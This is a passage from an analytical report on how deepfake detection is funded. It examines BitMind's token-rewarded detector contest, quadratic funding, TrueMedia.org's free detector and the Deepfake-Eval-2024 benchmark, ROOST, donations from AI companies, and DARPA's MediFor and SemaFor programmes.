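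Other miners make the fakes. *How BitMind's Self-Evolving Detection System Works* (Miyachi, 2026) gives an example in which a validator requests a realistic video of someone speaking in a Mario Kart T-shirt, and a miner makes one with a current video generator. The validator checks that the video fits the request and has signed metadata from the generator. Without the metadata check, a miner could submit a real video and collect a reward when the detectors classified it as real. These miners earn more for fakes that fool the current detectors.

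The accepted fakes go into a public collection, which by January 2026 held more than 600,000 images and 200,000 videos. Validators refresh the test material about every four hours. Each detector first takes a short entrance test, which weeds out weak models before they use up expensive computing. The full test combines recent fakes from the collection, public research datasets and a private set that miners can't see. Miyachi and Uys give the formula for a detector's score:

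s = (M^1.2 × B^1.8)^(1/3)

M measures how well the detector's verdicts match the truth, and B measures how close its stated probabilities come to the truth. Both run from 0 to 1. A detector with M = 0.9 and B = 0.6 scores 0.71, while one with M = 0.8 and B = 0.8 scores 0.80. The score therefore penalizes miners whose detectors are usually right but far too confident when wrong.

For each type of media, the best detector takes the entire detector reward for that round. To replace it, a challenger must beat its score by a margin that shrinks over time. With the values BitMind gives as typical, if a detector raises the record from 0.86 to 0.87, the next winner needs 0.895 at first and 0.88 after about a week. A rival scoring 0.885 would have to wait between four and five days to win. The margin discourages miners from taking the prize with a trivial change to someone else's model, but it also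 delays some real improvements. Because only the winner is paid, many teams may do the same work at their own expense.

Three of the four networks in BitMind's image detector follow the design of winning entries. BitMind retrained their final layers and added the fourth network itself.

BitMind offers 100 free requests a month and charges $100 a month for 10,000 or more, about a cent each, whereas Reality Defender's list prices run from 21 to 40 cents a scan. A newsroom with ten doubtful images a week could stay within the free allowance, and its reporters could use BitMind's phone app without any programming. Despite its token funding, BitMind mainly targets much the same customers as venture-funded detection companies, rather than newsrooms. According to TAO Times' *Two Subnets, One Model*, BitMind and another subnet, Yanez, are aiming a joint product at identity checkers, banks, financial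 technology firms and crypto exchanges.

### One day's payment

At one token per block, the subnet issues 7,200 tokens a day. CoinMarketCap's *BitMind price* listed the token at $2.29 in early December 2026. With the default split, a day's payment at that price was:

| Recipient | Share | Tokens | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet owner | 18% | 1,296 | $2,968 |
| Miners | 41% | 2,952 | $6,760 |
| Validators and their stakers | 41% | 2,952 | $6,760 |
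| Total | 100% | 7,200 | $16,488 |

The calculation assumes that the subnet issues tokens at the full rate and withholds none of the miners' share, although the rules allow it to. The dollar values are also optimistic, because CoinMarketCap showed no trading in the previous 24 hours and miners would push the price down if they all sold at once. At the same daily rate, payments would total about $6 million a year, including $2.5 million for miners.

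The budget swings widely with the token's price. At the token's peak of $11.32 in July 2025, 7,200 tokens were worth about $81,500. At its low of $1.53 in July 2026, they were worth about $11,000, though the danger from generators had not fallen to match. For a miner who rented graphics processors, a prize that covered the cost at the peak could have been too small a year later.

A newer version of the Bittensor rules makes the new TAO that flows into a subnet's pool even more sensitive to price. The network reduces the shares of weaker subnets by a factor of

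1 / (1 + (θ / share)³)

where θ is by default the 32nd-highest share. A subnet exactly at θ keeps half of its share. If its token then loses half its value while the others hold steady, it keeps only a ninth of a share that is itself half as large. The TAO going into its pool falls by about 89%, just when its miners most need buyers for their tokens.

### How good is the detector?

BitMind advertises 95% accuracy on real-world deepfakes. Miyachi and Uys report 86% for images and 73% for videos on Deepfake-Eval-2024, the collection of fakes that had circulated online. At its normal threshold, the video detector caught 58% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 14% of the real clips. BitMind may have measured the 95% on other files, but a customer who relied on that figure when checking videos would greatly overestimate the detector's accuracy.

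On that collection, BitMind still did about as well as the best commercial detector on images and slightly better on videos. The commercial vendors included Reality Defender. However, this field changes quickly, and the commercial results were about a year older than BitMind's April 2026 detector.

The better argument for the contest is that it keeps detectors current. Miyachi and Uys tested three successive versions of each detector on media from generators that were not represented in the oldest version's training data. Given one random fake and one random real image, the November 2025 version scored the fake higher 84% of the time, and the April 2026 version did so 90% of the time. For video, the figure rose from 86% to 94%. The newer versions had trained on output from those generators, so the gains show that retraining worked, not that the detectors can recognise unfamiliar fakes. BitMind's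 engineers also fine-tuned every version. A company with the same budget but no token rewards might have done as well, and the paper doesn't test this.

There is little independent evidence, and it is less favourable. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) tested three free detectors, including BitMind, and an experienced investigator on 150 images. BitMind was right on 68% of them. It correctly labelled 92% of the real images but caught only 52% of the fakes. All three detectors missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial avatar maker. The investigator, using only zoom, was right on 94% of the images. When BitMind and the investigator disagreed, the investigator was right 88% of the time.

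The test included only 90 fakes, so BitMind's true catch rate on such material could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The study also appeared before the April 2026 version. Miyachi and Uys accept the study's criticism that the detector misses many fakes, and their own figures at strict thresholds also show this.

### Gaming the contest

Miners have an incentive to tune their detectors to the test. Learn Bittensor's *anatomy of incentive mechanism* advises subnet owners to vary the inputs and supply their own random numbers, so that miners can't prepare answers in advance. On BitMind, one person could make fakes and also enter a detector. Under the old design, that person could have kept a list of the fakes and looked them up during the test. A submitted model that runs on someone else's machine can't access such a list.

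That prevents the crudest cheating, but miners can still train on the public collection and on the public datasets used for scoring. The private set and the steady supply of new fakes are meant to limit how much this helps them. There is some evidence that this works. In summer 2026, the April detectors flagged 92% of the images and 80% of the videos that miners had made more than two months after BitMind froze those versions. But the stream contained no real files, so the test didn't measure false alarms. The fakes also came from the contest's own miners, who may not use the same generators as fraudsters. The HeyGen images in the Dublin test show how completely a detector can fail on an unfamiliar generator.

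The scoring formula also has no separate reward for catching fakes at a very low false-positive rate, which a platform that scans every upload needs. It rewards overall accuracy and sensible probabilities, so a miner who gave up some overall score to meet that need could lose the whole prize.

Validators' pay depends partly on agreement with the majority, so a validator can cheat by copying other validators' scores to save the cost of testing miners. Bittensor designed a system called commit-reveal to prevent this. It hides new scores for a time, so copiers can repeat only old ones, but this helps only if the miners' ranking changes in the meantime. Bittensor also builds up a validator's claim on a miner's success gradually, so a validator who recognises a good miner early should earn more than one who follows later. But the default settings weaken this incentive by counting only the part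 of a score that validators with about half the stake support. A small validator who spots a good newcomer first therefore earns nothing from it until the others agree.

Copying probably matters less on BitMind's subnet, because BitMind tests the detectors centrally. It describes the contest as open to anyone but "centrally governed in model and data handling". But miners have to trust BitMind, which both runs the tests and sells the product built from the winning detectors.

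Lui and Sun measured how concentrated stake was on Bittensor, using records of about 121,600 accounts across 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts held a majority of the stake, enough to decide every score. A weighted median offers little protection against collusion when so few people need to take part.

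Lui and Sun also found that miners' pay rose with the miners' own stake and only weakly with "trust", which measured how far validators agreed about a miner. This doesn't show that staking raised miners' pay, because the payment formula uses the stake behind validators, not the miner's own, and successful miners who kept their earnings staked would produce the same pattern. Trust didn't measure accuracy, and Bittensor has since dropped it. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, which has its own blockchain AI business, and their data end the day before the February 2025 upgrade, so their figures are a reason to check the stakes on BitMind's subnet today but can't replace that check.

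They propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile. In their simulation, this raised the share of accounts needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But the simulation assumed that holders would keep the same accounts. A large holder could avoid the cap by splitting its tokens across many accounts, each below the limit.

### Quadratic funding

A better-known proposal has the same weakness. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl designed quadratic funding specifically for public goods. People make gifts to a project, and a sponsor tops them up until the total equals the square of the sum of the gifts' square roots:

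F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Under quadratic funding, a project that receives one gift of $100 gets nothing more from the sponsor. A project that receives a hundred gifts of $1 ends up with (100 × 1)² = $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. Many small donors therefore count for far more than one rich donor, whereas in Bittensor influence grows in proportion to stake.

Because the formula squares the sum of the square roots, a donor who gives slightly more than cᵢ raises the total by (√c₁ + … + √cₙ) / √cᵢ for each extra dollar. With a hundred equal gifts that is $100, so each donor decides as though 99 others would match the extra dollar. Donors who consider only their own benefit stop when the last dollar of funding is worth √cᵢ / (√c₁ + … + √cₙ) to them. These fractions add up to one across all donors, so the summed benefit of the last dollar equals its cost. This is Samuelson's condition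 for the right amount of a public good, and the formula meets it without anyone having to ask donors what a detector is worth to them.

The result depends on donors acting separately and each being a single person. Someone with $100 and 100 fake accounts can give $1 from each and turn a project's $100 into $10,000. If they also own the project, they gain $9,900 of the sponsor's money. Organisers therefore have to verify identities, which is expensive and unwelcome to people who use cryptocurrency to stay anonymous. Bittensor avoids this problem by weighting votes by stake, so 100 accounts with one token each have no more influence than one account with 100, but this leaves decisions to the people with the most tokens.

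Quadratic funding also needs a sponsor with a lot of money. If each of the 1,000 newsrooms that together want a $500,000 detector gave 50 cents, the formula would deliver the full amount, but the newsrooms would have paid $500 of it and the sponsor $499,500. A foundation or a government can use the method to learn which detectors people want, but one of them still has to pay.

### Who finally pays

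Bittensor raises money from its token holders through dilution. CoinGecko counts about 5.7 million BitMind tokens in circulation, and 7,200 new tokens a day add 2.6 million a year, or 46%. If the total value of the tokens stayed the same over that year, each one would lose about 32% of its value. People who stake their tokens lose less because they get some of the new ones. Holders of TAO also contribute, since the network issues new TAO to support the subnets' pools, but that cost is spread over every subnet.

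Miners can't pay for computing with BitMind tokens, however, so the dollars come from whoever buys the tokens from them. A buyer who hopes to resell at a profit needs a later buyer who will pay more. This can go on as long as people expect the subnet to become valuable. The token's fall from $11.32 suggests that many have already lost money on that expectation.

Customers could eventually take over the cost. *Deep-Dive into BitMind*, an undated analysis by onchainlu, describes token rewards as the company's current income and outside sales as a plan for later. To match the December 2026 payments, BitMind would need about 5,000 subscribers at $100 a month. Bittensor's payment rules don't require the company to spend that income on tokens, so token holders could lose money even if the product succeeds.

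The public has meanwhile gained something from their money. Anyone can download the collection of fakes and the testing software, though the trained detector remains private. Rival companies can train on the fakes without owning any tokens.

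## Philanthropy: TrueMedia.org and ROOST

BitMind's token holders helped pay for a public collection of fakes, hoping to profit from it. Philanthropists can fund such things without expecting a return, and can give them to people who would never become customers. In 2024 TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit in Seattle, used donations to run a deepfake detector that anyone could use for free, but it closed after nine months.

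### A free detector for the 2024 elections

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, founded TrueMedia.org because he expected a wave of AI-made disinformation in that year's elections. Uber co-founder Garrett Camp backed it through his foundation, Camp.org, according to the Seattle technology news site GeekWire. The team had about 15 people, including volunteers and interns.

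TrueMedia.org opened its detection service to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to the general public in September. Users pasted in a link to a social media post or uploaded a file, and the service ran it through several detectors. Six were TrueMedia.org's own and others came from outside suppliers, including Reality Defender, so a reporter could compare results without subscribing to anything.

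Under TrueMedia.org's terms of use, "anything you share will not be private", and the organization and its partners could use the files. This hardly matters for a clip that is already on TikTok, but a reporter with a leaked recording from a confidential source could not reasonably accept it.

By January 2025 the service had analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips. On 7 January TrueMedia.org announced, in *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025), that users would lose access after 13 January. Etzioni told GeekWire that the high cost of maintaining the service was one reason for the closure. The group had considered raising more money or becoming a for-profit business, but that did not fit its charter. It had also planned TrueMedia.org as a project for 2024, and Etzioni called the closure "a natural ending point". Reality Defender,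 which also began as a free election project, had instead become a company.

### What each check cost

In 2024, its only full year, TrueMedia.org spent $2,675,530, or about $45 for each of the 60,000 items. The total comes from its Form 990, the public financial report that American nonprofits must file with the tax authority each year, as republished by the website Siviq.

| Spending in 2024 | Amount | Per item |
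|---|---|---|
| Salaries, payroll taxes and benefits | $1,149,606 | $19.16 |
| Outside services | $675,183 | $11.25 |
| Rent | $192,958 | $3.22 |
| "Partners" | $187,529 | $3.13 |
| Information technology | $185,124 | $3.09 |
| Advertising, travel and other costs | $285,130 | $4.75 |
| Total | $2,675,530 | $44.59 |

Most of this went on people and premises, which would have cost about the same with half as many users. The costs most likely to rise with use are information technology and "partners", an undefined term in the filing that may mean fees to the outside detector companies. Together they come to about $6 an item. If only these two costs had grown with use, ten times as many items would have lowered the average cost to about $10 an item.

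Even $6 is much more than Reality Defender's list price of 21 to 40 cents a scan. But TrueMedia.org sent a file to several detectors, and the same budget also covered building its own models and labelling a large test collection by hand. The total may also be higher, because a sister charity, the TrueMedia Educational Foundation, could have paid some of the costs.

A donor could instead have spent the $2.7 million on subscriptions to Reality Defender's small plan, which costs $4,788 a year. That would cover about 560 newsrooms for a year, and would probably be better for a donor who cares only about getting this year's clips checked. But each newsroom would have results from only one supplier, and nobody would find out how accurate those results were.

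### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well detectors detect fakes in circulation. Researchers made most earlier test collections by applying a few known techniques to clean source videos. The new collection came mainly from TrueMedia.org's users, who often submitted a file because they couldn't tell whether it was real. The team added posts from X that readers had flagged as possibly manipulated.

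The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. It covers 52 languages, but nearly 79% of it is in English. Seven people, four of them interns, labelled the files. They searched for the original of each file, consulted fact-checkers such as Snopes and AFP, and looked for faults such as lip movements that didn't match the voice. They left out any file whose authenticity they couldn't determine.

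Chandra and colleagues then tested 22 commercial models from seven suppliers and open-source detectors, including three specialised in each medium. The table gives the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real file. Guessing would give 50%. The first two columns average the three open detectors for each medium.

| | Open detectors, older test sets | Open detectors, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best open detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
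|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 93% | 55% | 82% | 79% |
| Audio | almost 100% | 51% | 92% | 93% |
| Images | 97% | 54% | 73% | 90% |

The open detectors were close to useless on the new files. The paper's headline figures are average score drops of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though the video results in its table work out to a drop of about 41%. Guessing scores 50%, so a detector that starts near 100% and loses half its score does about as well as guessing.

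For the third column, the team retrained each open detector on 60% of the collection and tested it on the rest. The best open video detector then did slightly better than the best commercial one on this measure, though the commercial one remained slightly ahead on plain accuracy. Image detectors improved much less, probably because the collection had too few images to learn from. Chandra and colleagues infer that the commercial detectors may owe their lead mainly to well-chosen training data. If they are right, a donor who wants better free detectors should pay for data before new algorithms.

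The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because Chandra and colleagues didn't test any human analysts. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, which they treat as a minimum for analysts. They based that minimum on a check by the team's leader, who reviewed a sample of about a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 6.6% to 9% of them. But two people can agree on a wrong label, so the check doesn't show how accurate analysts are.

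The audio results also overstate how well the commercial products perform, because some of the labels depended on commercial detectors. When the labellers could not trace a recording, they called it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

The errors are useful to anyone building a detector. Retrained audio detectors were about 18% less accurate when the audio had background music, which forgers often add, and about 7% less accurate on languages other than English. Video detectors struggled when only some of the faces were fake.

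TrueMedia.org's contracts with its suppliers prevented Chandra and colleagues from naming the supplier of the best commercial image detector, information that any newsroom choosing a product would want. The detector was right for 99% of the images it flagged as fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The researchers also couldn't afford to run all 22 commercial models on the whole collection, so they tested them on part of it and ran only the best three for each medium on everything.

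Later detectors, including BitMind's, also make mistakes on the collection. But its fakes are now about two years old, and someone would have to collect new ones to update it. TrueMedia.org's users stopped supplying files when the service shut down.

### After the closure

Two weeks after the service closed, TrueMedia.org released its detection models, web application and X bot. *Open source release* (2025) explains that the licence allows commercial use because one of the group's goals was to "elevate the detection industry". Detection companies and researchers could benefit immediately, but journalists who had been pasting links into a web page would need a programmer and servers to run the code. The outside suppliers' detectors also still cost money.

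Publishing the detectors also let forgers test their fakes against them. That risk was probably small, because a detector soon loses its value if nobody retrains it. TrueMedia.org was more careful with the test collection, which it shares only with people who work at research institutions or can show they work on detection.

Later in 2025, Georgetown University took over the project. Researchers at its McCourt School of Public Policy run it, including Sejin Paik, TrueMedia.org's former product manager. Michelle De Mooy, one of the project's two leaders, argued in the school's *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown’s McCourt School* that universities had to act because federal legislation on deepfakes had stalled. GeekWire reported that the tool would be back online before the end of that year.

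The Georgetown project, which calls itself TrueMedia, was still inviting visitors to request access to a test version at the start of December 2026, whereas anyone could use the service in autumn 2024. Camp.org still supports the work, and the project is asking for more donations and technical help. A university can lower the cost by drawing on professors and students it already pays. But academics advance by publishing papers, so they have little career incentive to answer reporters' questions in the evening.

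### ROOST and shared safety software

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) gives away software for others to run. It launched in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, with more than $27 million for its first four years from foundations and companies including Google, OpenAI, the chat service Discord and the games platform Roblox. ROOST later put the total at $28.5 million, including gifts in kind. That averages about $7 million a year over four years, more than two and a half times what TrueMedia.org spent in 2024.

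The idea came partly from a bad experience at Discord. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) reports that Discord and other companies paid a start-up called Smyte to scan their users' posts for abuse and spam. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal. Discord had to build its own system, even though Snap, Reddit and others had already built similar ones without sharing them. TrueMedia.org's users had six days' notice, but they too depended on a single operator. A platform that runs its own copy of open software avoids that dependence.

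ROOST has since released Osprey, which lets platforms investigate and act on abuse as it happens, and Coop, a companion tool for content safety. It also worked with OpenAI to release gpt-oss-safeguard, an AI model that sorts content according to a policy the platform writes. The social network Bluesky uses Osprey in its safety work. The public evidence that Osprey works well there comes from ROOST, which has an interest in reporting success.

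None of these tools determines whether AI made a file. ROOST's early work concentrated on child sexual abuse material, and it leaves each platform to decide what to allow. Its software is useful after a detector has raised alarms and someone has to deal with them. The hypothetical platform in the first section, with 59,000 alarms a day, would need a queue, a screen for reviewing each file, and a record of the staff's decisions. Free software could save it the cost of building these, but it would still have to pay the reviewers.

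Platforms run ROOST's tools on their own machines, so ROOST's costs barely rise when they check more posts, whereas TrueMedia.org had to pay for the computing for every file it received. However, ROOST's approach mainly helps organisations with engineers. Osprey is useful to a small social network, which can install it, but not to a freelance reporter.

ROOST is also vulnerable to free riding. Platformer noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among the launch partners. They can still use the tools. When the funding for the first four years runs out in 2029, each platform will have a reason to hope that the others pay again.

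Donors also influence the work through gifts in kind. Roblox contributed a model it had built to find abuse in audio, and OpenAI contributed part of its safety system. These gifts are valuable and cost the donors little, because they have already paid for the development. As a result, ROOST's catalogue partly reflects what its donors needed for their own businesses. A deepfake detection project would want something different from Google or OpenAI, such as samples from unreleased image and video generators, which a company would be more reluctant to hand over.

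### Elections and upkeep

Donors tend to pay for detection when the danger is in the news, as it regularly is around elections. Reality Defender 2020 and TrueMedia.org both started in preparation for an election, and both times the expected surge in deepfakes did not happen. "There wasn't the tsunami of disinformation that we were worried about," Etzioni told GeekWire after the 2024 election. He admitted he had been wrong about the scale, but warned that society was still unprepared for a large, organised attack.

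One quiet election is weak evidence that a detector wasn't worth having, just as a year without a fire is weak evidence that insurance wasn't, but it does make the next donation harder to ask for. Many people also need detectors outside election season. Fraudsters and people who make sexual deepfakes of their classmates were as active in February 2025, after TrueMedia.org had closed, as they had been in October 2024.

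Donations are also easier to get for launching a detector than for maintaining it. A launch gives the donor an announcement and some press coverage, while later retraining goes unnoticed unless someone skips it. This is a serious problem for forensic detectors because so much of their cost comes after launch.

TrueMedia.org fits this account only in part. Gifts made up 96% of its income in 2024, and detection work brought in just $94,000. It ended the year with about $443,000, enough for two more months at its average rate of spending, so it needed another large gift to continue. But it reported spending nothing on fundraising. Camp's foundation was still supporting the project nearly two years later, so the donor didn't simply lose interest. The founder, Etzioni, went back to for-profit work and helped start an AI company called Vercept. His move shows that a small nonprofit can depend as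 much on one energetic person as on a rich donor.

The best protection against a donor's departure is to have several donors, as ROOST does. Several donors have to negotiate more over what to build, and they are likely to agree most easily on problems they all have.

### Donors whose money comes from AI

AI companies sometimes pay for the upkeep of open-source software. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which supports much of the world's shared software, announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. The donors were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. They belong to five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google's parent company owns DeepMind. Two security projects within the Linux Foundation, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, will manage the money.

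The grants are meant to help people who maintain open-source programs, many of whom now receive more reports of security flaws than they can handle. AI tools generate many of these reports, so the donors are helping to pay for a problem that their own products helped create. The work of checking AI-made fakes is the same kind of externality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, warned in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem and said maintainers needed active help sorting through the reports.

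A similar fund for deepfake detection seems unlikely. All these companies depend on open-source software and would suffer if it failed, but a forged video of a small-town mayor does them almost no harm. Donors give most reliably when they share the loss, which is one argument for the compulsory levies that some people have proposed instead.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more to give. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made the foundation the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that in December the foundation announced $40.5 million for community groups to support AI literacy, civic life and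 economic opportunity, which probably accounts for almost all of that total.

In March 2026 the foundation promised much more, at least $1 billion within a year, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing. Those totals cover all its programmes, including medical research.

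The OpenAI Foundation's share for "AI resilience", its name for protecting society from AI's risks, is smaller and harder to determine. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the programme. He wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Those grants were still awaiting approval, and it is unclear how much of the money has been paid out. The foundation also expects to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research "in the years ahead", but gives no date or split between the two. In October 2026 it still presented Zaremba's June essay as the programme's latest news.

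None of the resilience money is earmarked for detecting AI-made media or recording where files come from. Zaremba names four initial areas: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models themselves, and AI's effects on young people. The essay leaves room for others later. A donor could reasonably rank dangers by the worst that could happen, which would put an engineered virus that could kill millions of people far ahead of forged videos.

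The foundation also has a conflict of interest. Its wealth consists of rights and shares in a company whose products generate text, images and speech, so it would be paying for tools that sometimes make those products look bad. A test collection like Deepfake-Eval-2024 could show whose generator fools detectors most often. A research group that hoped for a second grant might hesitate to publish that ranking, even if nobody at the foundation mentioned it. Nothing suggests that the foundation has pressured anyone, but a group with several funders would have less to worry about.

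Critics have focused on the foundation's independence and the size of its gifts. Catherine Bracy, who founded the campaign group TechEquity, called the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", and Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, found the $40.5 million embarrassingly small, according to Granted AI, a company that sells software for grant applicants. The gift was about 0.02% of the foundation's stake, and even $1 billion is only 0.6%. American law makes private foundations pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it does not legally count as one. In its defence, it began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, and it can't give away much of its wealth without selling or donating shares.

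Gifts of a company's own products should be counted separately from gifts of money. In September 2026 OpenAI, rather than the foundation, committed $1 billion to helping hospitals, utilities and other essential services defend themselves against hackers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the commitment as subsidised access to the company's cybersecurity products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. Software costs much less to supply than to buy, so this may cost OpenAI well under $1 billion, and the recipients will get used to OpenAI's products. The help may still make them much safer, but a nonprofit can't use discounted software to pay people to label videos.

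### Paying for what has no buyer

The case for philanthropy is that it funds work no customer would have bought. A bank will pay for a detector that protects its own calls, but it has no reason to pay to check clips from reporters in other countries. A detector company has little reason to fund a public test that its own product might fail. TrueMedia.org provided both for less than $3 million, and Chandra and colleagues' results are still a useful warning to anyone relying on a detector's advertised accuracy. Government research grants can also pay for test collections, but the projects they fund rarely include a web page where a journalist can submit a link.

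The OpenAI Foundation has already accepted this argument in medicine. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. It argues that some data of enormous public value may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for it, a description that fits Deepfake-Eval-2024 well.

Medical data, however, stay useful longer than a detector does. Measurements of how a drug molecule spreads through the body will still be true in ten years, so a single large grant suits a medical dataset better than a detector, which needs funding every year.

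A donor who wanted to provide that could set up an endowment, an invested fund whose returns pay for the work. With a 4% annual payout, the endowment would need about $67 million to sustain TrueMedia.org's 2024 level of spending indefinitely, roughly half of what the OpenAI Foundation was preparing to spend on resilience in June 2026. Annual gifts of $2.7 million would cover the same spending with far less money up front, if someone was willing to give them in the years between elections.

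## Government money: DARPA's media forensics programmes and later contracts

TrueMedia.org spent about $2.7 million in its only full year. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, planned to spend more than ten times that on one detection programme in its 2018 budget year. A government can commit this much because it doesn't need customers or a profit. But the funding agency also chooses which problem to work on, and often decides who may use the result.

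### Grants, prizes and procurement

A research grant funds research that may not work out. Researchers receive the money as they work and keep it even if the detector performs badly. Academic researchers usually publish their findings, so others can build on them. DARPA relies more on research contracts, which resemble grants but set out tasks and deadlines. Under a common type of contract, the government covers the contractor's costs and adds a fixed fee, so the contractor takes little financial risk.

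A funder that offers a prize pays only if someone succeeds. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a 150-mile off-road course, but no vehicle finished. A year later it offered $2 million, and five vehicles completed a 130-mile course, according to The Cipher Brief's *DARPA's Focus on 'Manipulated Media' Lays Out Technology for Combatting Disinformation*.

Prizes also buy a lot of work for the money. More than 2,000 people entered a deepfake detection contest that Facebook launched in 2019, and they produced 35,000 detection methods, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The imitation game*. The prize was $1 million (Cooke, 2025, *Fighting Fakes and Liars' Dividends*), or less than $500 per participant. The best methods were right 82% of the time on Facebook's own material but only 65% on new deepfakes. As in BitMind's contest, most entrants earned nothing, which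 favours people who can afford to work for free.

In procurement, a government buys a tool for its own use. The company gets revenue and perhaps a reference that impresses other buyers. The public cannot use the tool, so it benefits only if the agency uses it well.

DARPA can also pay for a prototype that the government may later buy, under an agreement whose terms are more negotiable than those of an ordinary contract. The team must either include a participant that had less than $50 million of defence contracts in the previous year or pay a third of the cost itself. This gives large contractors a reason to bring in small detector companies.

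### MediFor

DARPA began its Media Forensics programme, MediFor, in 2016, before the word "deepfake" was in use. According to DARPA's *Media Forensics*, forensic tools at the time covered only part of the analysis, and no system could do all of it automatically. MediFor's researchers looked for inconsistent lighting, impossible geometry and metadata that didn't fit the picture. They also aimed to build a platform that combined the results of many detectors. One of the teams had experts from seven universities (Purdue University's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics*).

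In a February 2018 budget document, DARPA reported that MediFor cost $19.1 million in 2017 and had a planned cost of $28.9 million for 2018. It asked Congress for $23.0 million for 2019, which would bring the three-year total to about $71 million if granted in full. In the same document, DARPA described the aim as judging whether media is trustworthy "for military and intelligence purposes" and named operational commands and the intelligence community as the future users. It did not include newsrooms or courts in that description, though they have much the same problem.

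The military purpose probably brought the research forward by several years. Intelligence agencies already had to judge whether captured and online videos were authentic in 2016, when no investor had a reason to fund a deepfake detector, and they could justify the expense without showing that anyone else would pay.

MediFor also contributed to the Open Media Forensics Challenge, a public test in which outside teams try their detectors on the same files. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, runs the challenge. Fiscus, Guan and colleagues presented it at a MediFor demonstration day (*Open Media Forensics Challenge 2020*, 2020). Shared tests are a good use of public money because they help every buyer compare products.

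### SemaFor

MediFor's successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), started in 2020. It was based on the idea that generators make mistakes of meaning as well as leaving flaws in the pixels. A generated face may have earrings that don't match, or a news article may describe an angry crowd above a photograph of a calm one. DARPA's *SemaFor* argues that this favours defenders, because a forger has to get every detail right to avoid detection.

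The argument leaves out false alarms, which also accumulate as checks are added. Suppose a system runs 20 independent checks, each of which catches 10% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real files. If one failed check is enough to flag a file, the system catches 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of the fakes, but it also flags 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of the real files. A real photo might be flagged because the person in it chose to wear mismatched earrings, for example. An analyst with a few important files can investigate each alarm, but a platform that scans every upload would have too many to investigate.

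The programme went beyond detection. Attribution software was meant to infer whether a file really came from its apparent source, and characterisation software to judge whether someone had faked it with malicious intent. DARPA (2021) divided the work as follows:

| Task | Organisations leading teams |
|---|---|
| Detection, attribution and characterisation software | Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International, University of California, Berkeley |
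| A prototype that assembles the evidence for analysts | Lockheed Martin |
| Studying threats and devising test problems | Accenture Federal Services, Google with Carahsoft, New York University, NVIDIA, Systems & Technology Research |
| Data and regular large-scale tests | PAR Government Systems |

SRI's contract was worth $11 million, and Kitware's and PAR's were worth $11.9 million each, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. HigherGov's *HR001120C0126*, a listing for a contract that matches PAR's in location and price, shows an estimated average of 14 full-time staff. The government later cut that contract's maximum value to $11.2 million and extended it by six months, to the end of 2024. That is about $2.5 million a year, so DARPA spent nearly as much on SemaFor's data and tests as TrueMedia.org spent on all its work.

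Nextgov/FCW reported that SemaFor and RED had cost more than $100 million by early 2024. RED is a related project that tries to trace fakes to the software that made them. The same amount would have paid for 37 years of TrueMedia.org's free service at its 2024 rate of spending, although TrueMedia.org would have produced far less new research.

One tool built with SemaFor money first served prominent people such as presidents and generals. Researchers modelled how particular people talk, including small habits such as raising one side of the lip on a certain word. Kathleen Fisher, who ran the DARPA office responsible for SemaFor, gave the example of a fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell soldiers to surrender. The method needs a lot of genuine footage of the person, so it is much less help to a schoolgirl in a sexual deepfake, who may never have appeared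 in a public video. Will Corvey, SemaFor's later manager, told Nextgov/FCW that the tools were meant to be "intuitive and broadly accessible", but this one protects only people whose speech has been modelled.

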